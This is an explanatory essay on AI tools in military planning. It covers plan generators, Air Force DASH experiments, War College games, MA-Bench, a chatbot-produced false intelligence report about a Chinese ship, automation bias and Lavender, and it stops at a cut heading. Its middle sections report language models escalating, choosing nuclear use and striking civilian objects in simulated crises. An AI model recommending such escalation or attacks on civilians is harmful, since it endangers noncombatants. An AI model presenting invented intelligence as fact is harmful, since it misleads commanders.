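Secrecy rules can prevent a commander from giving the machine information it needs. Governments grade secrets by level and restrict the most sensitive to a short list of named people. A system approved for one level can't lawfully hold material from a higher one. Before typing a secret into a shared platform, a planner has to know which users, administrators and connected models can access the text, and Maven has more than 100,000 users. The prompt may also remain in a log, and a language model may include the secret in a summary for an officer who isn't cleared to read it. In a coalition, one ally may not be allowed to see what another has entered.

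Suppose only the brigade commander and three other officers know about the crossing in two days. The commander can still send the battalion the limit, "keep the bridge intact until Friday", without the reason. The software in the example can then no longer destroy the bridge, so it will block the road instead.

The software may then propose blowing deep craters in the road on the east bank to get a longer delay. The bridge would survive, as the limit requires, but on Friday the tanks would have no way off the far side. A planner who knew about the crossing would have seen that the road mattered too. When the reason for a limit has to stay secret, the commander must widen the limit to cover what the machine can't infer, and will sometimes miss something.

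The limits can also reveal the coming attack. Anyone who sees a list of bridges that nobody may damage before Friday can guess roughly where and when the attack will come. A commander can hide the important bridge by listing several unimportant ones with it, but each false restriction may rule out a better plan.

Human subordinates work under the same secrecy, so the battalion's major hasn't heard about the crossing either. But a major may notice bridging equipment on the road at night and reconsider the demolition, and the brigade commander can telephone and ask for the bridge to be left alone without saying why. With software, the safeguard is for someone who knows the secret to read the plan before anyone carries it out. That person may have to reject the plan without explanation. The staff should record the rejection as unexplained, and should not adjust the machine's weights to make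 them seem to explain it.

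## Having the machine draft and compare plans

After briefing the software as fully as secrecy allows, the staff can ask it for candidate plans, called courses of action. A program can now produce ten in a few seconds. Finding out whether they are any good is harder, because most of the public evidence comes from games and from short experiments run by organizations that want the software.

### How a plan generator works

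In *COA-GPT*, Goecks and Waytowich (2024) describe an early plan generator they built at the US Army's research laboratory around GPT-4 Turbo, a 2023 OpenAI model. The model is long out of date, but the paper explains each step clearly, and its test map has a river with four bridges.

The officer supplies the mission, a terrain description with the coordinates of each bridge, and a list of every unit on both sides with its type and position. A real staff would never have the exact position of every enemy unit. In some runs the model also gets a satellite image with the units drawn on it. The researchers add a few lines of doctrine on forms of attack and defense, and two commands the model may use: move to a point and fight anything on the way, or attack a particular enemy unit.

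The model then writes one or more plans, each with a name, a short overview and one command for every friendly unit. The overview must explain why the plan is feasible, why the gain justifies the risk, how it accomplishes the mission and how it differs from the other plans. These are standard Army tests, but here the model writes the argument that its own plan passes them. A separate program could easily check some of this, such as whether every unit has a valid order and enough fuel. It would catch the error in the sample plan in the researchers' own instructions, which uses a "move unit" command that isn't one of the two allowed.

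The researchers then ran the simulation in the video game StarCraft II, with units altered to resemble tanks, infantry and aircraft. Sixteen friendly units attack 17 enemy units, which a script sends to fixed positions at the crossings. The friendly units follow their opening orders until the battle ends.

The game scores each result by awarding 10 points for each unit that crosses a bridge and each enemy unit destroyed, and deducting 10 for each friendly unit lost or pulled back across a bridge. Suppose one plan gets ten units across and destroys twelve enemy units but loses eight, while another gets eight across, destroys eight and loses two. Both score 140, but a commander who has to fight again next week would probably prefer the second plan. The score also leaves out the condition of the bridges, and the game has no civilians.

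Finally, a person comments on the plan in plain language and the model revises it. To keep the test consistent, the researchers gave every plan the same two comments. One was to send both friendly aircraft against the enemy's aircraft. The other was to put only the scout unit at one of the bridges and split the remaining ground force between the two enemy artillery units.

On average, the plans written from text alone outscored earlier programs that had learned this scenario by trial and error. The best version of COA-GPT scored 3.4% below a human expert, who steered the units with a mouse and keyboard throughout the battle. COA-GPT also lost more friendly units than the expert or the earlier programs did. Goecks and Waytowich suspect this was because it couldn't change its orders once the fighting started.

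These results are weaker evidence than 50 simulated battles per version might suggest. The researchers ran five plans ten times each, but the game is mostly deterministic, so repeating a plan adds little information. The enemy never reacted to the plan except by opening fire. The two comments also contained good tactical advice, so some of the improvement after them came from the person who wrote them.

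### Planning against an enemy who replies

*Architecture of an AI-Based Automated Course of Action Generation System* (Park, Shim and Kim, April 2026) proposes software that covers the whole planning phase and gives much more attention to the enemy. One author works at South Korea's defense ministry and another at its defense research agency.

In one design, a language model reads the higher headquarters' order and extracts the tasks, purpose and constraints. Other programs map the terrain and weather and place enemy units on the map according to the enemy's doctrine, with artillery behind hills and command posts on high ground. As sightings come in, the software corrects the map and estimates where the unseen units are. It draws observed units with solid lines and estimated ones with dashed lines, so an officer can tell them apart at a glance.

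The software then drafts several enemy plans, picks the most likely one and simulates each friendly plan against it. It compares the friendly plans by their chance of success, expected losses and reliability, and shows the commander the phase at which each one gains or loses an advantage.

Park and colleagues report no test of the complete system, and some of their claims are optimistic. One is that, given the right data, current AI can generate all possible courses of action. Even in the small COA-GPT battle, if each of the 16 friendly units could either attack one of the 17 enemy units or move to one of the four bridges, each unit would have 21 choices and there would be 21^16 possible plans, more than a billion trillion. A generator can show only a sample of these, and the commander needs some idea of how it selected the sample.

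Simulating only the most likely enemy plan is also risky. Suppose the battalion at the bridge is comparing an assault along the road with a boat crossing upstream, and the software estimates a 70% chance that the enemy's reserves stay away.

| Plan | Success if the reserves stay away (70%) | Success if they arrive (30%) | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Assault along the road | 90% | 20% | 69% |
| Boat crossing upstream | 75% | 65% | 72% |

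Against the most likely enemy plan, the road assault easily beats the boat crossing, 90% to 75%. When the software accounts for both possibilities, the boat crossing comes out slightly ahead. This is why army staffs usually also test their plans against the enemy's most dangerous option. The result also depends heavily on the 70% chance that the reserves stay away. If that chance rises above 75%, the road assault becomes the better plan.

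### Language models, search and rules

Planning software existed long before language models, and older methods still do some parts of the job better.

| Method | How it produces a plan | Main strength | Typical failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rules | Applies doctrine and expert knowledge that people have written down | An officer can read why it chose the plan | Has no rule for a situation nobody foresaw |
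| Search | Tries many combinations of orders in a simulation and keeps the highest-scoring one | Can find options people overlook, and stays within hard limits | Exploits any error in the simulation or the score |
| Trial-and-error learning | Practices on simulated battles beforehand | Acts quickly once trained | Needs new training when the map or the forces change |
| Language model | Writes a plan from a description in ordinary words | Accepts almost any briefing and adapts at once | Can break a limit or leave out a fact without any sign of trouble |

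The program that previously held the record on the COA-GPT scenario had been trained on 112,000 simulated battles. The language model had not been trained on any, and it could have started planning for a different river immediately. This flexibility is the main reason armed forces want to use language models for planning.

The methods can also work together. A language model can draft the plans, a rule-based program can reject any that break a limit, and a simulation can score the rest. Park and colleagues argue for such a combination, partly because commanders need to see the reasons for a recommendation.

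### The Air Force's experiments

The US Air Force has tested planning tools with military crews since April 2025, in a series called the Decision Advantage Sprint for Human-Machine Teaming, or DASH. Each sprint takes place in Las Vegas and lasts about two weeks. Small teams of programmers write software while battle managers, who direct aircraft and weapons during a fight, try it in a simulation. The Air Force divides command and control into 52 decisions, and each sprint covers one of them. A larger event in 2026, called MASH, linked the three decisions from the first year.

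| Event | Task | People alone | With the software |
|---|---|---|---|
| DASH 1, April 2025 | Decide which actions are possible and allowed against an object | Baseline | Decisions seven times faster, three times as many valid answers |
| DASH 2, July 2025 | Match a weapon to a target | About 16 minutes for 3 options | About 8 seconds for 10 options |
| DASH 3, September 2025 | Build a full plan around an attack or similar action | About 19 minutes; 48% of plans viable | Under a minute; 97% viable for the best system |
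| MASH, May 2026 | All three tasks in sequence | 50 to 60 minutes for one tasking | Five or six taskings in about the same time |

In DASH 1, the battle managers worked through a scenario without help, then faced similar scenarios with the new tools. Because everyone did the unaided run first, practice may explain part of the improvement. Henley (2025), in *Air Force DASH sprint pioneers human-machine teaming for faster battle management decisions*, reports that the software made about as many errors as people did. Henley works in Air Force public affairs and wrote most of the official accounts of the series.

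Major General Robert Claude gave the times for DASH 2 from memory in an interview for The War Zone's *Air Force AI Targeting Tests Show Promise, Despite Hallucinations*. He also said that the machine's plans "weren't necessarily completely viable". For example, the software might pick a weapon with an infrared sensor without accounting for cloudy skies. He said this was partly because the programmers had only two weeks, which was too little time to build in checks.

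Colonel John Ohlund, who led the team behind the experiments, said in DefenseScoop's *AI tools accelerated battle management decisions during latest Air Force DASH wargame* that the machines were 16 times faster and produced 30 times as many solutions. But Claude's figures work out at 120 times faster and about three times as many solutions. The two officers may have been measuring different things, such as one typical problem and a whole session, but the Air Force does not seem to have published the data that would show whether they were.

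*Air Force experiments with AI, boosts battle management speed and accuracy* quotes Henley as saying that the machines' accuracy in DASH 2 was on par with people's. One company's recommendations were valid about 70% of the time, and a single fix would have raised this above 90%. Two companies' tools each produced more than 6,000 solutions to about 20 problems in an hour, or roughly 300 per problem. An officer who spent ten seconds on each solution would need 50 minutes to read the options for one problem, so the quality of the ranking matters far more than the number of options, as it does with a target list.

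### The 97% figure

In DASH 3, which produced the most impressive result, six company teams and one Air Force team wrote software to plan everything an action such as a bomber strike requires, including the route, refueling and support against air defenses. Crews from the United States, Canada and Britain took part. Ohlund said the best system's plans showed "97% viability and tactical validity" (Henley, 2026, *Human-machine teaming in battle management*).

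Henley does not say who scored the plans, what a plan needed to count as viable, or whether the scorers knew which plans came from a machine. The official account also omits the number of plans and the results of the other six systems. Those results matter because the Air Force compared the best of several systems with a general figure for people. A fairer test would compare the best system with the best crew, or the average system with the average crew.

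It is also odd that more than half of the trained crews' plans failed. They may have failed because the task involved equipment the crews don't normally use. A staff sergeant in DASH 2 told DefenseScoop that he lacked the training to make full use of other services' weapons and sensors. If the crews in DASH 3 had the same problem, the 48% partly reflects unfamiliar equipment, and software loaded with every system's data would have a real but narrower advantage. First Lieutenant Ashley Nguyen, a participant, described some of the machine's outputs as "about 80% solutions" that gave the crew a starting point.

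Ohlund's 97% and Claude's complaint about infrared weapons and cloud can both be right. DASH 2 tested the matching of weapons to targets, while DASH 3 tested the building of a whole plan, with software written for that task. Claude described a kind of failure without saying how often it happened, and Ohlund gave a rate for only one system. The simulation also couldn't fully represent weather. In DASH 3 the organizers introduced it by hand, as airfield closures or delays, so a plan that relied on an infrared weapon under cloud might have passed as viable. Even at 97%, a tool that produced 6,000 plans would produce 180 that don't work.

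### Linking the tools together

At MASH, each company's tool passed its output to the next. One listed possible actions, another matched weapons to them, and a third built the supporting plan. *Space Force integrates with Air Force in AI sprint* (Henley, 2026) presents the exchange of data between rival companies' software as the main achievement. Such an exchange lets a buyer replace one tool without replacing the rest.

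Errors also accumulate across a chain of tools. If each of the three tools is right 90% of the time and no later step catches an earlier mistake, the final plan is right about 73% of the time (0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9). The Air Force could easily measure this by scoring the output after each step. When DefenseScoop interviewed Ohlund for *Air Force, Space Force combine multiple AI tools*, his team was still analyzing the data, and he gave no error rate. The estimate of five or six taskings in the time of one comes from a single captain, who by then had another week of practice. The crews also acted as expert evaluators, while the developers sat behind them and changed the software in response to their comments. This is a good way to improve a tool, but it makes the crews less independent as judges of it.

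*DAF accelerates joint C2 with AI, Space Force integration*, a September 2026 release by Henley, describes another two-week sprint in the series, with a member of the Space Force leading the crew.

### Two games at the Army War College

Battle managers face problems that last minutes and have fairly clear aims. Higher staffs plan campaigns over weeks with debatable aims, and there is much less evidence on AI for that work. Wilcox and Metcalf (2026), in *AI Command and Staff*, open their article with a scene they acknowledge is fictional, in which a lieutenant colonel has 60 seconds to decide whether to fire on drones over the Baltics while an AI system warns her that delay is dangerous. The article then describes two real exercises from July 2025.

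In a game at the US Army War College on 18 July, one team of staff officers could use Donovan, a Scale AI product that ran OpenAI's GPT-4o on a classified network. The organizers had discouraged the team from using it at first because of problems in an earlier experiment. As soon as the rules allowed, the team asked it for a plan. The plan looked sound but didn't account for limited resources. The players noticed this half an hour into the game, yet one of them still defended the plan by saying, "The machine said it was okay." The team had organized its thinking around the machine's first draft, and according to Wilcox and Metcalf, the delay in changing course nearly lost it the game.

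In the other exercise, on 1 July, trainee Army strategists wrote policy proposals in response to a Chinese cyberattack. The students' final policy was far less aggressive than the machine's first recommendation. But none of them mentioned Taiwan, the most likely cause of a war between China and the United States, and it was also missing from the machine's output and the scenario.

Wilcox and Metcalf conclude that language models can't make the kind of inference needed in a situation without precedent, and that no amount of prompting will fix this. The exercise doesn't support that strong a claim. The students missed the same thing, and Wilcox and Metcalf don't report that anyone asked the machine which regional disputes the proposals had left out. A model trained on a good deal of text about China might well have answered "Taiwan". The exercise still offers a narrower but useful lesson, that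 a model given a narrow question tends to stay within it, so a staff can't count on the machine to raise what everyone in the room has forgotten. Wilcox and Metcalf call their evidence "anecdotal and experiential", and GPT-4o was already more than a year old at the time.

Their advice is more persuasive than their theory. They want planners to think about a problem before giving it to the machine, and to stop using the machine whenever they no longer understand the plan. A team that had drafted its own plan first would at least have had something to compare with the machine's.

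### Sound tactics, wrong strategy

The river crossing by boat did best in the simulation, but its landing site is the only one within artillery range of the neutral country that may soon allow supply flights. If stray shells land across the border, the army may lose that supply route even if the battalion gets its bridge. The crossing is a good tactical plan, but the software's score could not account for this risk.

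Park and colleagues leave strategy out of their design because it involves diplomacy and politics as well as military matters. That is a sensible limit for engineers, since political decisions are hard to simulate. But actions below the level of national strategy can also have political consequences, even a battalion's use of a few boats.

A penalty for angering the neutral government would help if someone on the staff thought to add it and could say how much delay or how many casualties the supply flights were worth. More often, an officer who follows the politics will have to read the top few plans and ask how each would look to people outside the battle. That officer should also read some low-ranked plans, because a score that ignores politics can push a politically better plan down the list.

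Speed makes this harder, because a simulation can compare the military results of 300 plans in the time a political adviser takes to think about one.

### Language models in simulated crises

Several researchers have tested how language models make political decisions. In *Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making* (2024), Rivera, Mukobi and colleagues had models run eight invented countries, choosing actions from a fixed list that ranged from negotiation to nuclear attack. All five models tested, which are now several generations old, escalated to some extent in patterns that were hard to predict, and in rare cases a model used nuclear weapons.

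*Red Lines and Grey Zones in the Fog of War*, by Toby Drinkall of the University of Oxford, used similar simulations to study targeting. He ran 90 crises set in three regions, with GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 and LLaMA 3.1 playing the countries. He counted how often each model chose to strike civilian objects, which the law of armed conflict forbids, and scored the strikes for expected civilian casualties.

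All three models attacked civilian objects, with breach rates between 16.7% and 66.7%. LLaMA 3.1 chose an average of 3.47 such strikes per simulation, and Gemini 2.5 chose 0.90. The models also became more tolerant of civilian harm as a crisis went on, with the average casualty score rising from 16.5 in the early turns to 27.7 in the late ones. A staff that consults the same model throughout a long crisis should therefore not assume that later plans will be as restrained as early ones.

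In *AI Arms and Influence*, Payne (2026) had three newer models, GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash, play opposing leaders in a nuclear crisis. He studied their reasoning as well as their actions, and found that the reasoning partly matched classic theories of strategy. These included Thomas Schelling's work on how leaders commit themselves to threats, Herman Kahn's on how crises escalate in steps, and Robert Jervis's on how leaders misread each other. Other results challenged accepted theory.

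The match with theory is hard to interpret. The models were probably trained on Schelling, Kahn and Jervis, or on the many writers who had read them, so they may be reproducing the theories more than confirming them. A model can discuss deterrence fluently and still recommend something reckless, so a planner can infer little about a plan's restraint from the quality of the argument for it.

### Do simulated crises predict anything?

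An officer might reasonably dismiss all of these tests as games. The model gets a brief description of an imaginary crisis and a role to play, with no lawyer, no allied ambassador and no rules of engagement from a higher headquarters. Listing nuclear attack among the available actions may suggest that someone is supposed to use it. A model trained on novels and films might also treat the crisis as a story, and in stories nuclear crises tend to get worse before they end. On a real staff, the model would draft options for people instead of acting as a head of government.

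Drinkall accepts much of this. He offers his work as a proof of concept and a way to compare models before anyone deploys them, and doesn't claim to predict how systems adapted for military use would behave. The thin scenarios matter less for comparing models. LLaMA 3.1 and Gemini 2.5 were given the same crises, so the scenarios alone can't explain why one chose nearly four times as many civilian strikes as the other. A richer scenario might still shrink or reverse the gap.

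In practice, an officer in a hurry may also give the model only two lines and no rules of engagement, which is closer to the prompts in these experiments than to a proper briefing.

Payne argues that AI simulation is a powerful tool for studying strategy, but only if researchers calibrate it against known patterns of human reasoning. If human experts escalate just as much in the same sparse scenario, the scenario is the cause. The War College students provide a small comparison of this kind. They ended up less aggressive than the machine, but they were one class on one day. For now, a bad result in a simulated crisis is a good reason to test a model further or look for a different one. But no result in a simulation shows how often the model would recommend something disastrous in a headquarters, and a good result isn't a reason to trust it there.

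### A test with fuller briefings

The best answer to the complaint about thin scenarios is to test models on more detailed ones. *MA-Bench* (Lafuente-Mercado, Sincero and colleagues, 2026) did this for mission analysis, the planning step that comes before any courses of action. Experts invented ten crises, each with ten to twelve documents such as an intelligence summary, the initial order and the commander's guidance. They also wrote 1,257 requirements that a good analysis should meet. Most of the researchers work for Scale AI, which sells planning software to the Pentagon, so the company had little commercial reason to make the models look bad.

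The best of 20 models, Muse Spark 1.3, got 62% of the items right. Across the benchmark, models met 58% of the requirements when a single document stated the answer, 49% when they had to combine several facts and 33% when they had to infer something that no document stated. About six in ten failures were omissions. Giving the models more time to reason made little difference.

One crisis concerns an American operation to protect civilians in Cuba. The commander's guidance also calls for plans for regime change, which need separate approval. A good analysis has to identify the conflict between these two tasks, because the United States would look like an invader if it let them merge. The models were weakest at inferences like this and the one about the neutral country. They also left out simpler things. One document named seven partner governments in a table, and a brief by Claude Opus 5 cited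 that table three times but wrote only "willing regional partners", without the names a logistics officer would need to arrange fuel.

Each brief also contained three to five of the mistakes the experts had listed in advance, such as treating an unconfirmed report as fact. The content filter of another model, Claude Fable 5.1, cut off nine briefs partway through, across two of the ten crises.

An AI model did the scoring. The researchers checked it against four trained planners, and it matched the majority view on 78% of the verdicts that had one. The planners often disagreed with each other, so the exact scores are less reliable than the broad pattern. No human staff wrote briefs for the same crises, so nobody knows whether people would do better than 62%. The benchmark also doesn't test whether a model would escalate. But its finding about omissions is useful to anyone who reads a machine's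 plan, because a plan can leave out something vital even when everything in it is true.

### What to ask of every draft

A planner should therefore require each draft to come with its assumptions, the information it didn't use, and the fact that would overturn it. The machine's backbrief covers some of this, but it comes before the plan and concerns the order. These statements concern the plan itself, so they will differ between two plans for the same mission. For the boat crossing, the note might read as follows (the content is invented).

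> The recommendation assumes a 70% chance that the enemy's reserves stay away and a current slow enough for loaded boats. It does not take into account this week's diplomatic reports or the engineers' survey of the far bank, which the software could not open. The recommendation would change if the chance that the reserves stay away rose above 75%, or if there were any sign that the neutral government objects to fighting near its border.

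The assumptions should be specific enough for someone to check. "The weather will be suitable" is too vague, whereas an assumption about the current can be checked because an engineer can measure it. The two plans in this example are so close that the most important detail is whether the 70% came from an intelligence officer or was the model's own guess.

The list of unused information should be based on a record, kept by the software that supplies the documents, of which ones it sent and which it couldn't open. The model's own account isn't reliable enough, since a language model's output can say it used a report that never reached it. The software's record will reveal the missing survey, but it won't show when a model received a document and ignored half of it, as happened with the seven partner governments. An officer should therefore pick the two or three documents that matter most and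 look for their main points in the plan.

The fact that would overturn the plan is the most useful of the three, because it shows the staff what to find out next. If a drone can look for the enemy's reserves before the battalion launches its boats, the commander can keep both plans open until it reports. With a simulation, the staff can find the tipping point by changing one number at a time until the plans' ranking changes. With a language model, an officer can change one fact in the briefing, for example by saying that the reserves have withdrawn, and ask for a new recommendation. The officer should run each version several times, because the model may give different answers to the same briefing. If it recommends the boats every time, with or without the reserves nearby, its choice didn't depend on them.

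Asking for these statements won't guarantee good ones. The MA-Bench instructions named every step of the analysis, including identifying the information the commander still needs before deciding. The models met only 31% of the requirements on that step, their worst result. Before reading the machine's answer, an officer should write down the fact he or she thinks would change the plan. At the river, an officer who had been following the news would probably have written down the neutral government, and could then see at once whether the machine had considered it.

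## Checking a machine's plan or report before approving it

Without such a note, an officer can do little more than reread the machine's plan and check that it still sounds sensible.

A real check takes time, information that didn't come from the machine, enough knowledge to judge that information, and the freedom to say no. Suppose the software recommends a strike on a rocket launcher by the bridge and describes the nearest building as an empty warehouse. The officer needs a few minutes to make a telephone call, and somebody to call, because opening the same record on another screen will only show the same description. If the liaison officer answers that patients have been queuing there since March, the officer has to understand what that means for the strike and be able to stop it, even if a colonel wants forty targets hit by noon.

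Officers can easily lose the freedom to refuse, even if nobody forbids it. If an officer can approve a target with a click but must write a paragraph to reject one, a tired officer will approve more of them. Lost competence takes longer to restore than the freedom to refuse. Shanahan, who complained of how few trained targeting staff he could find, also said that a command has no excuse for failing to verify its intelligence, as The Decoder reports. A command without trained targeting staff may be unable to meet that standard.

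### The Chinese ship

In the spring of 2026, during the war with Iran, an intelligence report circulated in the US military. According to the report, a Chinese ship in the Middle East was carrying components of a nuclear weapons program. Lillis and Cohen (2026) revealed the episode on 18 September in a CNN article, *US military had close call after using AI for false intelligence report*.

According to Ynetnews' *AI error nearly led US to seize Chinese ship*, the analyst who wrote the report worked for Special Operations Command, which oversees America's commando forces. The command's Pacific branch, in Hawaii, had supplied some intelligence about the ship's cargo manifest, and the analyst asked a chatbot about it. The chatbot combined open-source information with signals intelligence from intercepted communications and wrongly identified the cargo. The analyst then used AI again to turn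 the findings into a standard intelligence report, and sent it out.

Commanders treated the report as they would any other. Four sources told CNN that the military moved toward intercepting the ship, and two of them said that armed personnel were preparing to board and aircraft were already in the air. Hindustan Times' *US military AI blunder* keeps this difference in sourcing, which most other retellings omit. Shortly before the planned boarding, officials looked at the report more closely and discovered that AI had helped produce it and that the chatbot had got the cargo wrong. They called off the operation, and the ship continued its voyage, according to The Maritime Executive's *AI Mistake Nearly Led U.S. Military to Board a Chinese Ship*.

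One source told CNN that the report "almost started a war", but that is a guess about how China would have reacted. An armed boarding on false grounds would have been a serious incident between two nuclear powers, though Beijing might only have protested.

### How the chatbot dropped out of view

| Step | What a reader could have seen at that point |
|---|---|
| Intelligence on the manifest arrives from Hawaii | A report from a known office, which a reader could telephone |
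| The analyst questions a chatbot | A question and an answer, obviously from a chatbot |
| The chatbot combines open and secret material | One conclusion, with the two kinds of evidence run together |
| AI puts the findings into the standard format | An intelligence report |
| The report circulates | The same report, with no reason to doubt it |

Formatting the chatbot's output as a standard report hid its origin from readers. A commander who had received the chat itself would probably have asked somebody to check the manifest before sending aircraft. The standard format suggests that a trained analyst has weighed the evidence, and military officials trust this kind of document, according to Știrile ProTV's *Un raport generat cu AI a dus SUA aproape de o operațiune*, a Romanian account that closely follows CNN's.

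The report already had the cargo wrong, so the formatting didn't make it any less true. An analyst who typed it by hand, without the chatbot, would have misled readers just as badly. But typing a report is slow, and an analyst who has to explain how we know a claim is true may notice that there is no good answer, whereas software can fill in that explanation in a second.

Mixing the sources did harm too. Suppose, as an invented example, that the manifest lists industrial pumps and an intercepted call mentions a customer with ties to a weapons laboratory. Neither fact shows that the pumps are going to the laboratory, but a summary can easily imply that they are. A reader who saw the two facts separately could notice that nothing connects them. The Indian Express' *How an AI chatbot’s false nuclear warning almost triggered US-China war* says that the analyst fed the chatbot the mixture of secret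 and public material, while most other accounts say that the chatbot did the mixing. If the analyst supplied the mixture, he or she had at least seen the evidence, but if the chatbot did the mixing, it may have used intercepts that the analyst never read.

American intelligence agencies' analytic standards, set out in a directive known as ICD 203, already call for analysts to describe how good their sources are and to separate evidence from their own judgments. Nobody has said publicly whether the ship report did either. Jacquelyn Schneider, a former Air Force intelligence officer now at Stanford's Hoover Institution, told Keating that bad intelligence officers have always left out the uncertainty behind their data. She thinks AI makes it much easier to feel confident in an assessment and much harder to see where the data came from.

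### What remains unknown about the ship

The story comes entirely from four unnamed people who spoke to CNN. Many outlets retold CNN's report within days, but their articles don't independently confirm it. Details also changed in the retelling. CNN's sources spoke of components, but the headline of TechRadar's *It almost started a war* refers to "nuclear arms on board".

According to The Straits Times' *Flawed AI-linked intel almost led US to board China ship* (2026), CNN could not find out what the ship was really carrying and did not say where it was bound. It is also unclear whether the chatbot was a commercial or government product. The distinction may matter less than it seems, because a former senior official told CNN that the internal tools are "mostly just copies of the commercial stuff wearing lipstick" (quoted in Hindustan Times). Nobody has said what checks the report went through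 before release, whether the analyst ever suspected a mistake, or what made officials look again at the last moment.

The most useful missing fact is what kind of error the chatbot made. Press accounts call it a hallucination, the usual word for a statement that a language model has made up. If the chatbot invented an item, anyone could have caught the error in a minute by checking the manifest. If it misjudged the use of a real item, only someone who knows which pumps and valves a nuclear program buys could have caught it.

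The Pacific command and the Pentagon didn't answer CNN's questions. Senators Mark Warner, Jack Reed and Chris Coons, all senior Democrats on committees that oversee defense or intelligence, asked for inspectors general to investigate this case and the Minab strike. They wrote that no distributed intelligence report should contain AI-generated errors, least of all one that might lead to action against a nuclear power. Gulf News' *3 US Senators seek probe of US military AI failures* notes that the material the senators released doesn't independently establish what happened.

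One of CNN's sources said similar errors had turned up elsewhere in the intelligence agencies since these tools spread, but did not say how many. Others said AI had increased the pressure on analysts to publish quickly, and that young analysts were more inclined to trust it.

### Automation bias

Automation bias, the habit of trusting a machine too readily, causes two kinds of error. People follow a wrong recommendation, as the analyst did with the cargo, or they miss something because the machine gave no warning, as when Maven's users expected it to point out stale records.

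Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick measured both kinds of error in *Does Automation Bias Decision-Making?* (1999). Students did simulated flying tasks with accurate instruments, and some also had an automated aid that was usually right. When the aid did not report an event that the instruments showed, students with the aid responded correctly 59% of the time, compared with 97% for students without it. When the aid gave an instruction that the instruments contradicted, students followed it about 65% of the time.

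The largest study in a military setting is Michael Horowitz and Lauren Kahn's *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (2024), which surveyed 9,000 adults in nine countries, including the United States, China, Russia and Japan. Each person tried to identify aircraft as friendly or hostile, then saw advice attributed to either a human analyst or an AI system, and could change the answer. Horowitz and Kahn also varied how competent the adviser was said to be. People with the least experience of AI were slightly inclined to distrust it. Those with a little knowledge relied on it too much, and the effect leveled off among those who knew the most.

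The respondents were members of the public who faced no consequences for a wrong answer, so we can't infer from the study how often officers would err. The curve is still worrying for anyone who plans training, because the Army's eight-hour course for Maven operators may be about long enough to take a wary beginner to the point where people trust the machine most.

Professional expertise helps, but less than one might hope. In *Automation Bias in Mammography* (2023), Thomas Dratsch and colleagues had 27 radiologists assess breast scans with suggestions they believed came from an AI system.

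| Radiologists | Correct when the suggestion was right | Correct when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 80% | 20% |
| Moderately experienced | 81% | 25% |
| Very experienced | 82% | 45% |

The beginners did about as well as the veterans when the suggestion was good, so a supervisor would see little difference between them on an ordinary day. The veterans did better only when the suggestion was wrong, and even they missed more than half of the errors. This fits the complaint about young analysts. It also suggests that a senior officer's signature on a report is a weaker guarantee than it looks.

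Wharton researchers reported in January 2026 that people who use language models spend less and less time examining the results, which they call "cognitive surrender". A Princeton paper the next month found that a chatbot's flattery gives users false confidence and strengthens the views they already held. Defense One (2026) describes both studies. A model that tends to agree is a particular risk for an analyst who half suspects a weapons shipment and words the question accordingly.

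Brittain-Hale and Soldaat (2026), in *AI, Automation Bias, And The Defence Of Clausewitzian Command Judgement*, write that people in high-stakes settings accept demonstrably wrong advice 60 to 80% of the time. The rate for the students in the flying tasks is within that range, but the rate for the veteran radiologists probably isn't. The rate depends too much on the task and the people for one range to be a reliable estimate for a headquarters. Few public experiments appear to have measured it in serving officers. The Army War College player who defended a flawed plan because a machine had approved it is a single case from one game, so it doesn't show how common this behavior is.

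### The USS Vincennes

People also make fatal mistakes when the machine is right. On 3 July 1988 the American cruiser USS Vincennes was fighting Iranian gunboats in the Strait of Hormuz when an aircraft took off from Bandar Abbas, an airport that both civilian and military planes used. About seven minutes later the ship shot it down. The aircraft was an airliner, Iran Air Flight 655, and all 290 people on board died.

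The ship's Aegis combat system tracked the airliner correctly. Its recordings show the aircraft climbing steadily and sending a civilian identification code, but crew members in the control room reported that it was a military F-14 descending toward the ship. The Navy's investigation, led by Rear Admiral William Fogarty, concluded that stress and the expectation of an attack had probably led them to distort the data without realizing it.

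The crew had accurate information, training and the authority to hold fire, but almost no time. They were also in the middle of a battle, so they expected to see an attack from the air. The display made matters worse by giving the aircraft's altitude as a number, so an operator had to remember the previous number to tell whether the plane was climbing. A display that showed the word "climbing" might have saved the airliner.

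The case suggests that a headquarters cannot solve automation bias by teaching officers to distrust machines. An officer who overrules the software because of a strong hunch may be repeating the error of 1988. The better habit is to look for one more piece of evidence when the officer and the machine disagree.

### Lavender

The best-known allegation of rubber-stamping concerns Israel's war in Gaza. In April 2024 the Israeli outlet +972 Magazine published interviews with six unnamed Israeli intelligence officers about a system called Lavender. They said it had marked as many as 37,000 Palestinians as suspected militants in the early weeks of the war. One officer said he spent about 20 seconds on each target before approving a strike, mainly to confirm that the person was a man. The officers said the army knew from checking a sample that about 10% of the people marked were not militants or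 had only loose ties to an armed group.

The Israeli military denied the main claims. It said it doesn't use an AI system that identifies terrorists or predicts whether someone is one. It described Lavender as a database that helps analysts cross-reference intelligence, not a list of people approved for attack. It also said analysts must examine each target independently under international law and the military's own rules.

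The military and the officers could be describing the same software, the military how its rules intended it to be used and the officers how they used it in the first weeks. An outsider can't settle this without the approval records, which the military has not published. If 10% of the names on a list are wrong, a reviewer who checks that each target is male will find very few of the mistakes. If that rate held for all 37,000 names, about 3,700 people were on the list by mistake.

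### How long each reviewer gets

At the pace of the Iran war's first day, 1,000 targets in 24 hours, one reviewer working without a break would have had about 86 seconds per target. Twenty reviewers dividing the targets would have had about 29 minutes for each. If the twenty had worked 12-hour shifts, only ten would have been on duty at any time, which would have cut the time to about 14 minutes per target.

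| Reviewers | Per target, with everyone working 24 hours | Per target, on 12-hour shifts |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 86 seconds | 43 seconds |
| 5 | 7 minutes | 4 minutes |
| 20 | 29 minutes | 14 minutes |
| 60 | 86 minutes | 43 minutes |

If a rule requires two people to look at every target, these times fall by half. They include all the reviewer's work, from opening the file and reading it to waiting for an answer from another office and writing down the result.

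The table illustrates what such a pace demands and is not a record of what Central Command did. Staffs normally review planned targets in the days before a strike, and nobody has published how long these reviews took. But Air Force Times, citing The Washington Post, reports that the software generated hundreds of strike coordinates during those first 24 hours, so at least some of the work was probably done under this kind of time pressure.

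In fourteen minutes, a reviewer can compare an old photograph with a new one but doesn't have time to call a provincial health office or find the one officer who has visited the town. A commander can therefore decide which checks a target needs, time a few of them, and then use the table in reverse to find how many targets the reviewers can handle. If a proper check takes 45 minutes, twenty reviewers on 12-hour shifts can handle 320 targets a day.

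### How many errors get through
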